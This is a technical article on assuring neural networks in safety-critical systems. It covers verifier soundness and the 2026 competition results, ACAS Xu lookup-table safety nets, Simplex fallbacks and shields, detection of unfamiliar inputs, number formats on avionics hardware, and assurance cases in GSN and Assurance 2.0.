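The operations inside a network also affect how precisely it can be verified. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a verifier can represent it exactly by treating each piece as a separate case. A transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and passes others through softmax, a curved function. Straight-line bounds on these operations are only approximate, and the errors build up through the layers.

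The selection of instances also exaggerates the contrast. The transformer benchmark leaves out the properties that a basic method could prove and allows 100 seconds for each of the rest, while the VGG16 instances have an average limit of 20 minutes. The results therefore don't show that a typical property of a small transformer is harder to prove than a typical property of VGG16.

The Relusplitter benchmark shows that a network's size doesn't by itself determine how hard it is to verify. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units, meaning units that could be either active or inactive. This makes the network harder to verify. An engineer can estimate whether a proof is feasible by counting the undecided units in the region of interest, or by trying a verifier on a few examples.

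### Training a network to be provable

Developers can train a network to make its properties easier to prove. In certified training, the training program calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a small region around each training image. It then adjusts the weights to reduce both ordinary errors and the chance that the bounds allow a wrong answer. Networks trained this way have tighter bounds but are less accurate.

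Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved that no change within ε makes the answer wrong. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image.

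| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

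This is a large loss of accuracy, since ordinary training produces CIFAR-10 classifiers that are more than 95 per cent accurate. At 2/255, the normal network misclassifies about one image in six, and the verifier can't certify about one in three. The changes are also so small, at 2 brightness steps in 255, that a person would hardly notice them.

The timeouts make it hard to tell which network is more robust. If every unfinished property at 2/255 were true, the wide network would have a certified accuracy of 74.6 per cent and the normal one 72.6 per cent, which would reverse their order. Settling the question could take a lot of computing time, as the wide network's 1,433 timeouts alone used more than 16 days.

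Certified accuracy combines proof with statistics. For each certified test image, the verifier has proved that nearby images get the right answer. But the figure of 66 per cent is an estimate from a sample, and it applies to new images only if they resemble the test images. When the network is in service, a verifier can prove that its answer for a new image stays the same for nearby images, but not that the answer is correct, because nobody has labelled the image.

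### Can the verifier be trusted?

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier may lead people to use a dangerous network, whereas an incomplete one may lead them to reject a good one.

The organisers of the 2026 competition counted 1,135 wrong answers, but most were less alarming than false proofs, because the count includes missing and invalid counterexamples. A new tool, Agate, gave 955 of the wrong answers, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58. SobolBox gave only two, but it reports a property as true when an extensive search finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. An engineer who needs a proof should check that a tool reports "verified"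 only when it has proved the property.

Even a record with no wrong answers is limited evidence that a tool is sound, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. They detect a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns full points. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This might be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed almost every property for which an attack could find a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, so its result needs confirmation.

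*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports a precedent with the same transformers, in which the α,β-CROWN team helped to uncover a fault in a rival verifier, Marabou. Marabou passed part of the problem to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed when a counterexample should have been possible.

**Benchmarks with known answers.** Some benchmarks solve this problem with instances constructed to have known answers. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, into networks, using a construction like the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools solved all 100 instances, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers. SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples that are hard for ordinary attacks to find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the 60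 SoundnessBench instances, α,β-CROWN gave one, and PyRAT gave none but solved only 21.

**Rounding.** Verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores most fractions only approximately. Katz and colleagues state that Reluplex limits rounding errors but doesn't guarantee soundness. Its 2017 results were therefore strong evidence but not strict proofs. Three separately developed tools agreed on all 186 ACAS Xu instances, so a serious error there is unlikely.

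More careful verifiers allow for their own rounding, but they usually prove a property of an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. The network in the product also rounds, so the proof may not hold for it. Rounding can also make the result depend on the order of the calculation. In the common double-precision format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

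Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this effect into an attack and found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable to it. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network behaves well as an exact mathematical function but can give different answers on a particular computer.

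The attacker must be able to tamper with the network and know where it will run. An honest developer is unlikely to create such a network by accident, though rounding can still reverse an answer when two scores are almost equal. The safest response is to commit to specific hardware, a number format and an order of operations, and then verify that exact version. Another solution, suggested by Szász and colleagues, is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap for proofs based on how fast a network's output can change.

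Rounding also affects counterexamples. The competition used to accept inputs slightly outside X, so the organisers could in principle accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same property. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within X. If the output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use that result to penalise another tool's proof.

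**Proof certificates.** Users would need to trust less software if verifiers supplied their reasoning in a form that a separate program could check. For the small network, a certificate that y is at most 2 could list three cases:

1. If h₁ is inactive, then y = h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2.
2. If both units are active, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
3. If h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is correct. It doesn't have to reproduce how the verifier chose the cases, so it can be much shorter and easier to inspect than the verifier. Ladner and colleagues cite several research projects that produce such certificates, and describe making them compulsory in the competition as a longer-term goal. A certificate about the ideal network doesn't remove the rounding problem.

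**A verifier written largely by AI.** Certificates would be particularly useful for Vibecheck, the tool that came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines several known techniques with a fast branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. Vibecheck solved 3,108 instances with no recorded errors, while nnenum, an established verifier from the same university, solved 1,378 and gave 58 wrong answers.

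This is impressive and suggests that AI can greatly reduce the cost of building verification tools, but it doesn't show that Vibecheck is sound. If its 1,947 accepted proofs were independent tests and the organisers had recognised every mistake, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.15 per cent on its rate of false proofs. The organisers can't recognise every mistake, so the true limit is higher. If each proof came with a certificate, users wouldn't have to rely on this record or on the quality of AI-written code.

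### What a proof leaves out

A correct proof is only as useful as the property it proves. Reluplex found 35 networks that violated property 2, because "clear of conflict" could be the worst-scoring advisory even when the intruder was far away. The developers later decided that this was acceptable, since the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory and so may continue to advise a turn after the danger has passed. The decision may well be right, but dropping a property after a network violates it needs as much scrutiny as relaxing a requirement after a failed test. The counterexamples did help by giving the developers specific situations to judge.

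Sometimes a property seems natural, but nobody has trained the network to satisfy it. The 2026 competition included 50 new monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. An engineer would have to work out whether each counterexample matters for safety or merely shows that the property was too strict.

A property can also be too weak. A network that always outputs "clear of conflict" is perfectly robust, since no change to its inputs alters its answer. A network that misclassifies an image of a pedestrian as a post may misclassify every similar image the same way. Local robustness shows that the answer is stable, but the engineer needs other evidence that it is correct.

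A property proved about a network describes its numerical inputs and outputs, so engineers must still connect it to safety requirements, which concern the physical world. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide a complete proof into three steps: proving a property of the network, showing that it implies a property in real units such as metres, and showing that the whole system is safe in its environment. For example, a network might advise aircraft on how to avoid each other. If the software that converts a distance in feet to the network's scale contains a mistake, the aircraft can get the wrong advice even though the proof about the network is valid. Proving that the aircraft avoid each other is called closed-loop verification, and it also requires a model of how both aircraft move.

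The last limit is that a proof covers only the inputs in X. A proof about changes of 2/255 doesn't cover snow, a scratched lens or a pedestrian seen from a new angle, all of which alter an image far more. Text has a similar problem. The competition's sentence classifiers receive each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, and the designers define X as the smallest box that contains a set of rewordings. A user's rewording may lie outside that box, and the box may contain points that match no sentence. These classifiers are also tiny compared with GPT-type models.

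For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write X as ranges of distance, angle and speed, and the aircraft can check whether its current readings fall within them. The designer can therefore restrict the network to inputs covered by a proof, but must then decide what the aircraft should do for all other inputs.

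## Designing protection around the model and moving it to its target hardware

A designer can accept that a model will sometimes be wrong and build the rest of the system so that the model's errors do no harm. How to do this depends on what the designer can check the model against. In collision avoidance, this is a table with every answer. In other systems, it may be a simple controller that engineers have verified, a rule about forbidden actions, or only the training data. The trained model must then run on the product's own computer, where small differences in arithmetic can change its answers.

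### The ACAS X safety net

Even the reduced horizontal table for ACAS X needs at least 4 GiB of memory, about eight times what a recent flight management computer has. A safety net stores the table's answers only where the network gets them wrong. Christensen and colleagues build one in three steps:

1. They train each network to choose the table's advisory at every grid point. On a workstation, this took about 77 hours for the 40 horizontal networks and 269 hours for the nine vertical ones.
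2. They run the trained network on every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. They store each point where the two differ, with the right advisory, in a small lookup table.

In use, the unit rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in the small table. If the point is there, the unit issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network, which gives the right advisory at all the remaining points.

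| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points in the lookup table | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

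Both systems fit into the available memory, and ACAS X needs a new advisory only once a second. The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point however poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the lookup table longer. There are no unseen grid points, so the generalisation gap is zero, which is also a simple answer to EASA's demand for a generalisation bound.

The saving in memory is less convincing, because the 4 GiB figure is for a much larger table than the ones these networks replace. A plain array with one byte per grid point would hold every advisory in about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical system, in both cases smaller than the safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, roughly the size of an array with half a byte per point. They present their work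 as a demonstration of the method, and nobody has yet shown how large a safety net for the full ACAS X would be.

Engineers can also compress the table exactly, without a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) writes each state as a string of bits and turns the table into a diagram that tests one bit at a time. Where two branches lead to identical decisions, the diagram stores them once. One table of nearly 90 million states became a diagram with 483,638 nodes. By combining diagrams, engineers can also check a property of the whole table and get an exact counterexample if the property is false.

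Boniol and colleagues also compared five older public networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the states where the correct advice is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of the states where it is a turn. A safety net would correct these errors at the grid points, but a team whose specification is a finite table should try an exact diagram first.

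### Why grid points and regions support different claims

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) built an earlier safety net from proofs about regions of the input space. They divided that space into 304,000 boxes whose edges lie on the table's grid values. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network could give only advisories consistent with the table's. A fast bound-propagation tool ran first, and two exact solvers, one of them Reluplex, handled the boxes it left undecided. Any box without a proof went into the safety net. The work covered a single time value and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

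A proof about a box covers every state inside it, including those between grid points. But if the table gives "weak left" at one corner and "clear of conflict" at another, either advisory may count as consistent. The newer check establishes the exact advisory, but only at the grid points, so the unit rounds each state to a grid point before using the network.

Bearings in the horizontal grid are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an intruder's position sideways by about 3,100 feet at a range of 40,000 feet. The advisory matches the table for the rounded position, but the designer needs a separate argument that it is also safe for the actual position. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the original implementations interpolate between grid points instead of rounding, while Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest point. A team must decide which rule is the specification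 before it can call the grid check complete.

### A verified fallback: the Simplex pattern

Most learned components have no table of right answers, but a simple action may still keep the system safe. The Simplex pattern, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001, has since spread to flight control and spacecraft. It has an advanced controller (which can be a neural network), a simple verified controller, and a decision module that chooses which one is in charge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller need not do the same job as the advanced one. A delivery robot's simple controller might only bring it to a stop. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so its simple controller is harder to design.

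The decision module must switch while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a network drives a car at speed v, the module checks every T seconds, the car can accelerate at up to a, and the fallback brakes at b. The module must switch if the distance to an obstacle is less than:

d = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second, with T = 0.1 seconds, a = 2 and b = 6 metres per second squared, d is 36.0 metres. The car can brake to a stop in 33.3 metres, but the module has to start braking earlier than that because the network might accelerate until the next check. For systems without such a formula, the module can use reachability analysis, which calculates a set containing every state the system could reach in a given time.

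The team can make the safety claim without proving anything about the network, but it must assure the safe controller, the decision module, the switch and the measurements they use. The measurements are the weak point, because a pedestrian missed by a learned detector won't trigger a switch to the safe controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the pattern to perception and favours combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor, which are less likely to fail together.

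Every safety margin also causes some unnecessary switches. If the team adds 10 metres to d to allow for errors in the measured distance, the car will sometimes brake hard when it doesn't need to, and the car behind may hit it. A variant called Neural Simplex passes some information from the safe controller to the network so that the system needs the fallback less often.

Interventions that are safe individually can still cause a failure together. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such filters protect the vehicle without checking whether it can still finish its task, for instance within its remaining budget. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes that the problem is harder when several vehicles each have their own safe controller, because the designer must also reason about how the controllers interact. For example,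 two aircraft could collide if each avoids the other by turning towards the same empty airspace.

### Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield lets the network control the system and intervenes only in individual actions. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes shields as monitoring or correcting unsafe actions to enforce a formal rule. The collision-avoidance systems include a simple rule of this kind. They exclude a climb advisory immediately after a strong descent advisory, then choose the highest-scoring remaining advisory.

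Most shields have to look further ahead. For a warehouse robot approaching a shelf, accelerating may be harmless now but leave no way to avoid a collision a second later. The designer can work backwards from the collisions:

1. Mark every state in which the robot has hit something.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more states.
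4. In each unmarked state, permit only the actions that can't lead to a marked one.

If the robot starts in an unmarked state, it always has at least one permitted action. This guarantee depends on the rule, the model of how actions change the state, and the program that calculates the permitted actions, so the team must assure all three.

False alarms come mainly from cautious assumptions in the model. If the designer assumes that any person nearby might suddenly run at the robot, the shield may block all movement in a busy aisle. A shield also needs a rule that a computer can check, such as "keep one metre from every shelf", which a designer can write in terms of positions. A rule like "make only sensible changes to the company's network" is too vague to check.

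### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If there is no suitable rule, a designer can at least try to detect when the model is unlikely to work. Range checks miss strange scenes in permitted conditions, so the designer needs an out-of-distribution detector, which looks for inputs unlike the training data.

Hodge and colleagues say the detector must also catch inputs from inside the operational design domain that the model never learned because of gaps in its training data or faults in the training. On a European car, the detector must therefore catch a rare European traffic sign as well as a Chinese one.

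The review by Hodge and colleagues covers dozens of methods. Some raise an alert when the model gives no class a high probability, although networks can also give high probabilities to inputs unlike any in their training data. Others measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training examples. A third group uses a second network trained to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, and raises an alert when the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. In one comparison the review cites, no method was best on every dataset, but the simple check on the highest probability did best overall.

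An alert is useful only if the system can respond to it, for example by calling a human operator or switching to a safe fallback. The response may depend on the cause. Getting closer may make a blurred road sign readable, but it won't help with an unknown kind of sign. Some changes are also too slow to show up in a single input, such as plants growing around an agricultural robot over weeks.

The team must show that the detector rarely misses an unfamiliar input, but has no representative sample of inputs that nobody foresaw. Hodge and colleagues warn that detectors can do well on the kinds of unfamiliar data used in development but poorly on new kinds. A strong reliability claim is therefore about as hard to support for the detector as for the model.

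False alerts can outnumber real ones. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 per cent of such images but also flags 1 per cent of normal ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be genuine. At 30 images per second, there would be about 18 false alerts a minute, which no operator would tolerate for long. The team could require several alerts in a row, but this would delay the response, and false alerts would often still get through because consecutive images are so similar.

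### Proofs about the controller and the machine together

A team can sometimes prove that a network controls a machine safely without a fallback. The verifier starts with a set of possible initial states, bounds the network's outputs for that set, and uses the equations of motion to bound the states the machine could be in when the network next acts. It then repeats these steps from the new set. Any overestimate carries into the next step, so the calculated set can grow until it includes unsafe states that the machine would never reach.

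Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an annual comparison of tools for this closed-loop verification. Four tools attempted 12 problems, some with several variants, for a total of 23 cases. Between them, the tools proved the required property in 14 cases and found violations in seven. Here are some of the results:

| Problem | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
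| Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows | Four tools proved it | 0.1 to 3 seconds |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set altitude and hold it there | Two tools proved it; one could not decide | 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Steer a robot past an obstacle, with ordinary training | Two tools proved it | 2 and 7 minutes |
| The same, with training for robustness | Four tools proved it | 2 to 33 seconds |
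| Keep an aircraft's position and attitude within limits | Three tools found a violation | 2 to 7 seconds |
| Balance a pole on a cart | One tool proved it for a smaller starting set | 4 minutes |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit | Two tools could not decide | – |

The proof for the pole covers only 40 per cent of the starting range in each of four dimensions, or 2.6 per cent of the original volume. One reason is that the network acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. For the spacecraft, the permitted speed depends on its distance from the target. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but at one corner of the starting set the spacecraft is only about 0.007 metres per second below the limit, so even a small overestimate makes the proof fail.

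The vertical collision-avoidance problem shows that safety depends on the pilot's response as well as the network. An intruder is about 130 feet below an aircraft that is already descending, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. At a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved this for a pilot who always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same network, they found a violation for a pilot who always chooses the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. The violation is not yet a near-collision, since the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally. The results cover only these two fixed ways of responding, and a real pilot may mix them.

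The controllers in the competition have at most about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, so these methods are still far from handling a network that drives a car from camera images. A team with such a network will usually find it easier to prove that a simple fallback is safe than to prove the same of the network.

The results also depend on how accurately the model describes the finished product. Three tools proved a property of a pendulum whose controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that the fourth tool treated the controller as responding continuously and found a violation.

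### Giving the model an exact meaning

In the second V of the W-shaped lifecycle, engineers must show that the version that runs on the aircraft computes the same function as the trained model, or that any difference is too small to matter. Valot and colleagues call this semantics preservation, and in their 2025 paper they derive the permitted difference from the model's requirements.

Suppose the average error must be at most 0.07 and the trained model's is 0.053. If no output of the aircraft version differs from the trained model's by more than 0.017, the aircraft version will also meet the limit. The engineers calculate this allowed difference for every requirement and adopt the smallest, which was 0.008 for a network that estimates an aircraft's weight. They can then test the aircraft version by comparing its outputs with the trained model's, without knowing the true weights.

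A small difference is easier to achieve if the description of the model leaves little open. Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail:

| Level | What the description fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas | How the computer stores numbers |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range | The order of the calculations |
| SL2 | The order of every operation, and the approximations for functions such as exponentials | How the hardware carries out each operation |
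| SL3 | The use of registers, memory and arithmetic units, and the rounding rules | Nothing that affects the result |

Developers often export models in ONNX, a common exchange format. Valot and colleagues find that ONNX roughly reaches SL0, although some definitions lack critical details. It falls short of SL1 because it doesn't define what happens when a result is out of range. For example, a signed 8-bit integer can't exceed 127, so one computer might turn 127 + 1 into −128 and another might leave it at 127. None of the code generators they considered could handle the weight estimator's main operation, so they rebuilt the model by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software.

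They then compared several versions of the weight estimator with the trained model on 4,288 test inputs:

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on a server | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
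| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

Changing the processor made almost no difference, but the number format mattered a great deal. The suitable formats depend on the model. For a second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, 14-bit integers failed.

These figures are the largest differences in a sample, so other inputs could produce larger ones. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.07 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, on the share of similar inputs with a difference above 0.008. Valot and colleagues suggest stating such a probability alongside the permitted difference and leave a strict proof to future work.

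### The helicopter weight estimator

In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) set the stricter requirement that the aircraft version give exactly the same outputs as the trained model. Helicopters have no weight sensor, so operators add up pessimistic figures for the airframe, crew, fuel and payload. The network instead estimates take-off weight from 14 flight measurements, such as speed and engine power, taken twice a second for 12.5 seconds. The project assumes assurance level C.

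The average error had to be below 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight, and was 1.9 per cent on the test data. Valot and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test results and estimated with 99 per cent confidence that the average error would stay below 2 per cent on similar flights. A set of rules marks the model's estimate as invalid if the measurements leave the operational design domain. The system design also includes a learned detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it uses unsupervised learning, which the draft ED-324 excludes.

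The original network contained functions that were slow to calculate or had no upper limit, so the engineers changed it to make it easier to implement. The new version limits the outputs of these functions to between 0 and 1. This can reduce accuracy, so the developers may have to train the network further, but it also lets engineers use interval arithmetic to prove that no intermediate result will exceed the range of its number format.

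The engineers store the weights in a separate data file and limit the weights' total size. They designed the code to work for any weights within that limit, so they can replace the file after retraining without changing the program. They still have to test the new model's accuracy, but they can keep the existing evidence about the code.

Four of the five floating-point versions matched the trained model exactly on every test input. The fifth failed because its compiler used fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds but rounds only once, at the end. With three-digit decimal numbers, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 if the computer rounds the product first, but 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end. The fused result is more accurate, but it differs from the trained model's. A stricter compiler setting removed the difference.

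Each estimate had to take less than 1 millisecond. Valot and colleagues measured the running time on two avionics processors, at 900 and 300 megahertz, and found that speed was not a constraint for this model. A certification project would also need the worst-case running time, with allowances for memory delays and for other programs running on the same chip.

### Compilers for larger networks

Networks that process camera images often need a specialised accelerator chip, which makes the compiler harder to check. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) studied an open-source accelerator that depended on TVM, a general-purpose compiler. TVM transforms a network so many times that an inspector would struggle to trace an instruction back to the original model.

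They wrote a simpler compiler that works in separate steps and saves the result of each. The accelerator multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, so the compiler first pads a 20 by 20 matrix with zeros to 32 by 32. It then splits the matrix into four blocks and writes the blocks to one file and the instructions to another. An inspector can check each step and compare the accelerator's output with a reference result that the compiler also produces.

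Faure-Gignoux and colleagues used this compiler to run LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, in simulators of the accelerator. The accelerator takes 8-bit integers as inputs and weights, adds up their products in 32 bits, and reduces the results to 8 bits. An applicant would therefore also have to show that the model still meets its requirements at this precision. Neither of the two networks in the 2025 comparison did so even with 10-bit integers.

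## Writing and reviewing the assurance case

By the time a model runs on its target hardware, the team has requirements, data records, test results, measurements and perhaps some proofs. An assessor could check each of these and still not know whether together they show that the system is safe. In the assurance case, the team sets out its argument that they do, so that other people can look for faults in it.

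Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and the consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the two main notations for writing safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the research behind both notations to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic.

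### A worked case in Goal Structuring Notation

A GSN diagram has a claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. Each kind of element has its own shape, except that assumptions and justifications are both ovals, marked with the letter A or J:

- **Goal:** a claim that is either true or false
- **Strategy:** the way the team divides a goal into smaller goals
- **Solution:** a piece of evidence that supports a goal directly
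- **Context:** a definition, or a limit on what the argument covers
- **Assumption:** a statement that the argument relies on but doesn't support
- **Justification:** the reason for a choice, such as a limit on a failure rate

Weaver, Despotou and colleagues point out in *Combining Software Evidence* that developers can use such a diagram to see which evidence they need, and reviewers can use it to judge whether the complete set is enough.

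The example below is an invented assurance case for a network that advises an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. Its proof resembles those that Katz and colleagues obtained for ACAS Xu.

| Label | Element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | Within the operating conditions, the network's advice is acceptably safe |
| C1 | Context | One intruder, with distance, angle and speeds inside listed limits |
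| C2 | Context | "Acceptably safe" means that hazard 1 never occurs and hazard 2 occurs in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| C3 | Context | Version 1 of the network, identified by a checksum of its weights |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately about each hazard that the advice could cause |
| A1 | Assumption | Hazards 1 and 2 are the only ones |
| G2 | Goal | Hazard 1: the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead |
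| Sn1 | Solution | A verifier's proof for every input in a region X |
| A2 | Assumption | X includes every such situation, even with the largest possible sensor error |
| A3 | Assumption | The verifier is sound |
| A4 | Assumption | The network on the aircraft gives the same advice as the network that the team verified |
| G3 | Goal | Hazard 2: with 95 per cent confidence, the network advises a turn towards the intruder in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters |
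| Sn2 | Solution | 30,000 simulated encounters without such a turn |
| A5 | Assumption | The simulated encounters are independent and have the same mix of conditions as service |
| A6 | Assumption | The simulator is accurate, and the program that checks the results recognises every turn towards an intruder |
| A7 | Assumption | Nobody used these encounters to develop or choose the network |

The number of simulated encounters comes from the rule of three, since 3/30,000 is 1 in 10,000. The top goal, G1, covers only the network's advice. Avoiding a collision also depends on the aircraft's sensors, its controls and the other aircraft, so the case for the whole aircraft would include G1 as one branch among several.

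In a full case, the team would replace most of the assumptions with goals that have their own evidence. To support A4, for example, it could compare the two versions of the network, as Valot and colleagues did for their helicopter weight estimator.

### Claims, arguments and the place of a proof

CAE expresses the same content with fewer symbols. It has claims, evidence and argument nodes, which explain why the lower claims are enough to establish the upper one. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's in London, and John Rushby, of SRI, have developed a stricter form of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. The author of such a case states the conditions for each step in a "sideclaim", which also needs support.

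Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate a claim about what the evidence is from a claim about what it means. This makes it easier to see how far the proof in the example reaches:

1. The verifier reported that the property holds for every input in X. The evidence is its output.
2. As an exact mathematical function, the network never selects "clear of conflict" for an input in X. This follows if the verifier is sound.
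3. The network on the aircraft never selects "clear of conflict" for an input in X. This follows if rounding and the compiler don't change the advice.
4. The network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead. This follows if X covers every such situation, including sensor errors.

The proof establishes only the claim about the mathematical function. The team needs evidence about the hardware and the sensors to support any broader claim. The proof also can't show that the list of hazards is complete, and it can't support the limit on hazard 2, because meeting that limit depends on how often each type of encounter happens in real airspace.

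### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a recorded flight in which the network turned towards an intruder. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For instance, the developers might have seen some of the 30,000 test encounters. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence itself is sound. For example, a proof about X is valid, but a sensor error could make an intruder directly ahead appear to be outside X.

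The team can answer a defeater with more evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim. To answer the objection about sensor errors, it could enlarge X by the largest error and run the verifier again. If the verifier then found a counterexample, the objection would have exposed a real fault.

AI systems can now suggest many defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 that an AI system generated for two industrial assurance cases. One case had 317 nodes and covered adaptive cruise control. The other had 506 and covered the equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One defeater is that nobody has analysed the internal workings of the cruise control's radar and machine-learning system, so its failures may be unpredictable. This is true of almost any neural network, and an objection is more useful if it names a situation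 that someone can test.

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote *Assurance 2.0* (2020) after seeing that conventional cases worked poorly for autonomous systems that use machine learning. They want an assessor to work in a fixed order, starting with the logic. Each step should be deductive where possible, meaning that its conclusion must be true if the claims below it are true. In the example, "we have dealt with hazards 1 and 2" implies "the advice is acceptably safe" only if there are no other hazards. To make this step deductive, the author therefore has to write down A1, which they could leave out of a looser argument.

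The assessor then looks for defeaters. The team must either defeat each one or accept it as a residual doubt and show that the remaining risk is negligible. The case is finished when it is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. This standard is reasonable for the proof about X but very hard to meet for a network that recognises pedestrians, because an unfamiliar scene is always credible new information. A truthful case for such a network will list substantial residual doubts, and someone with authority will have to decide whether to accept them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set the thresholds for that decision.

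### Putting a number on confidence

Many researchers have tried to calculate how confident an assessor should be in the top claim. They usually assign a probability to each piece of evidence and combine these probabilities step by step up the argument.

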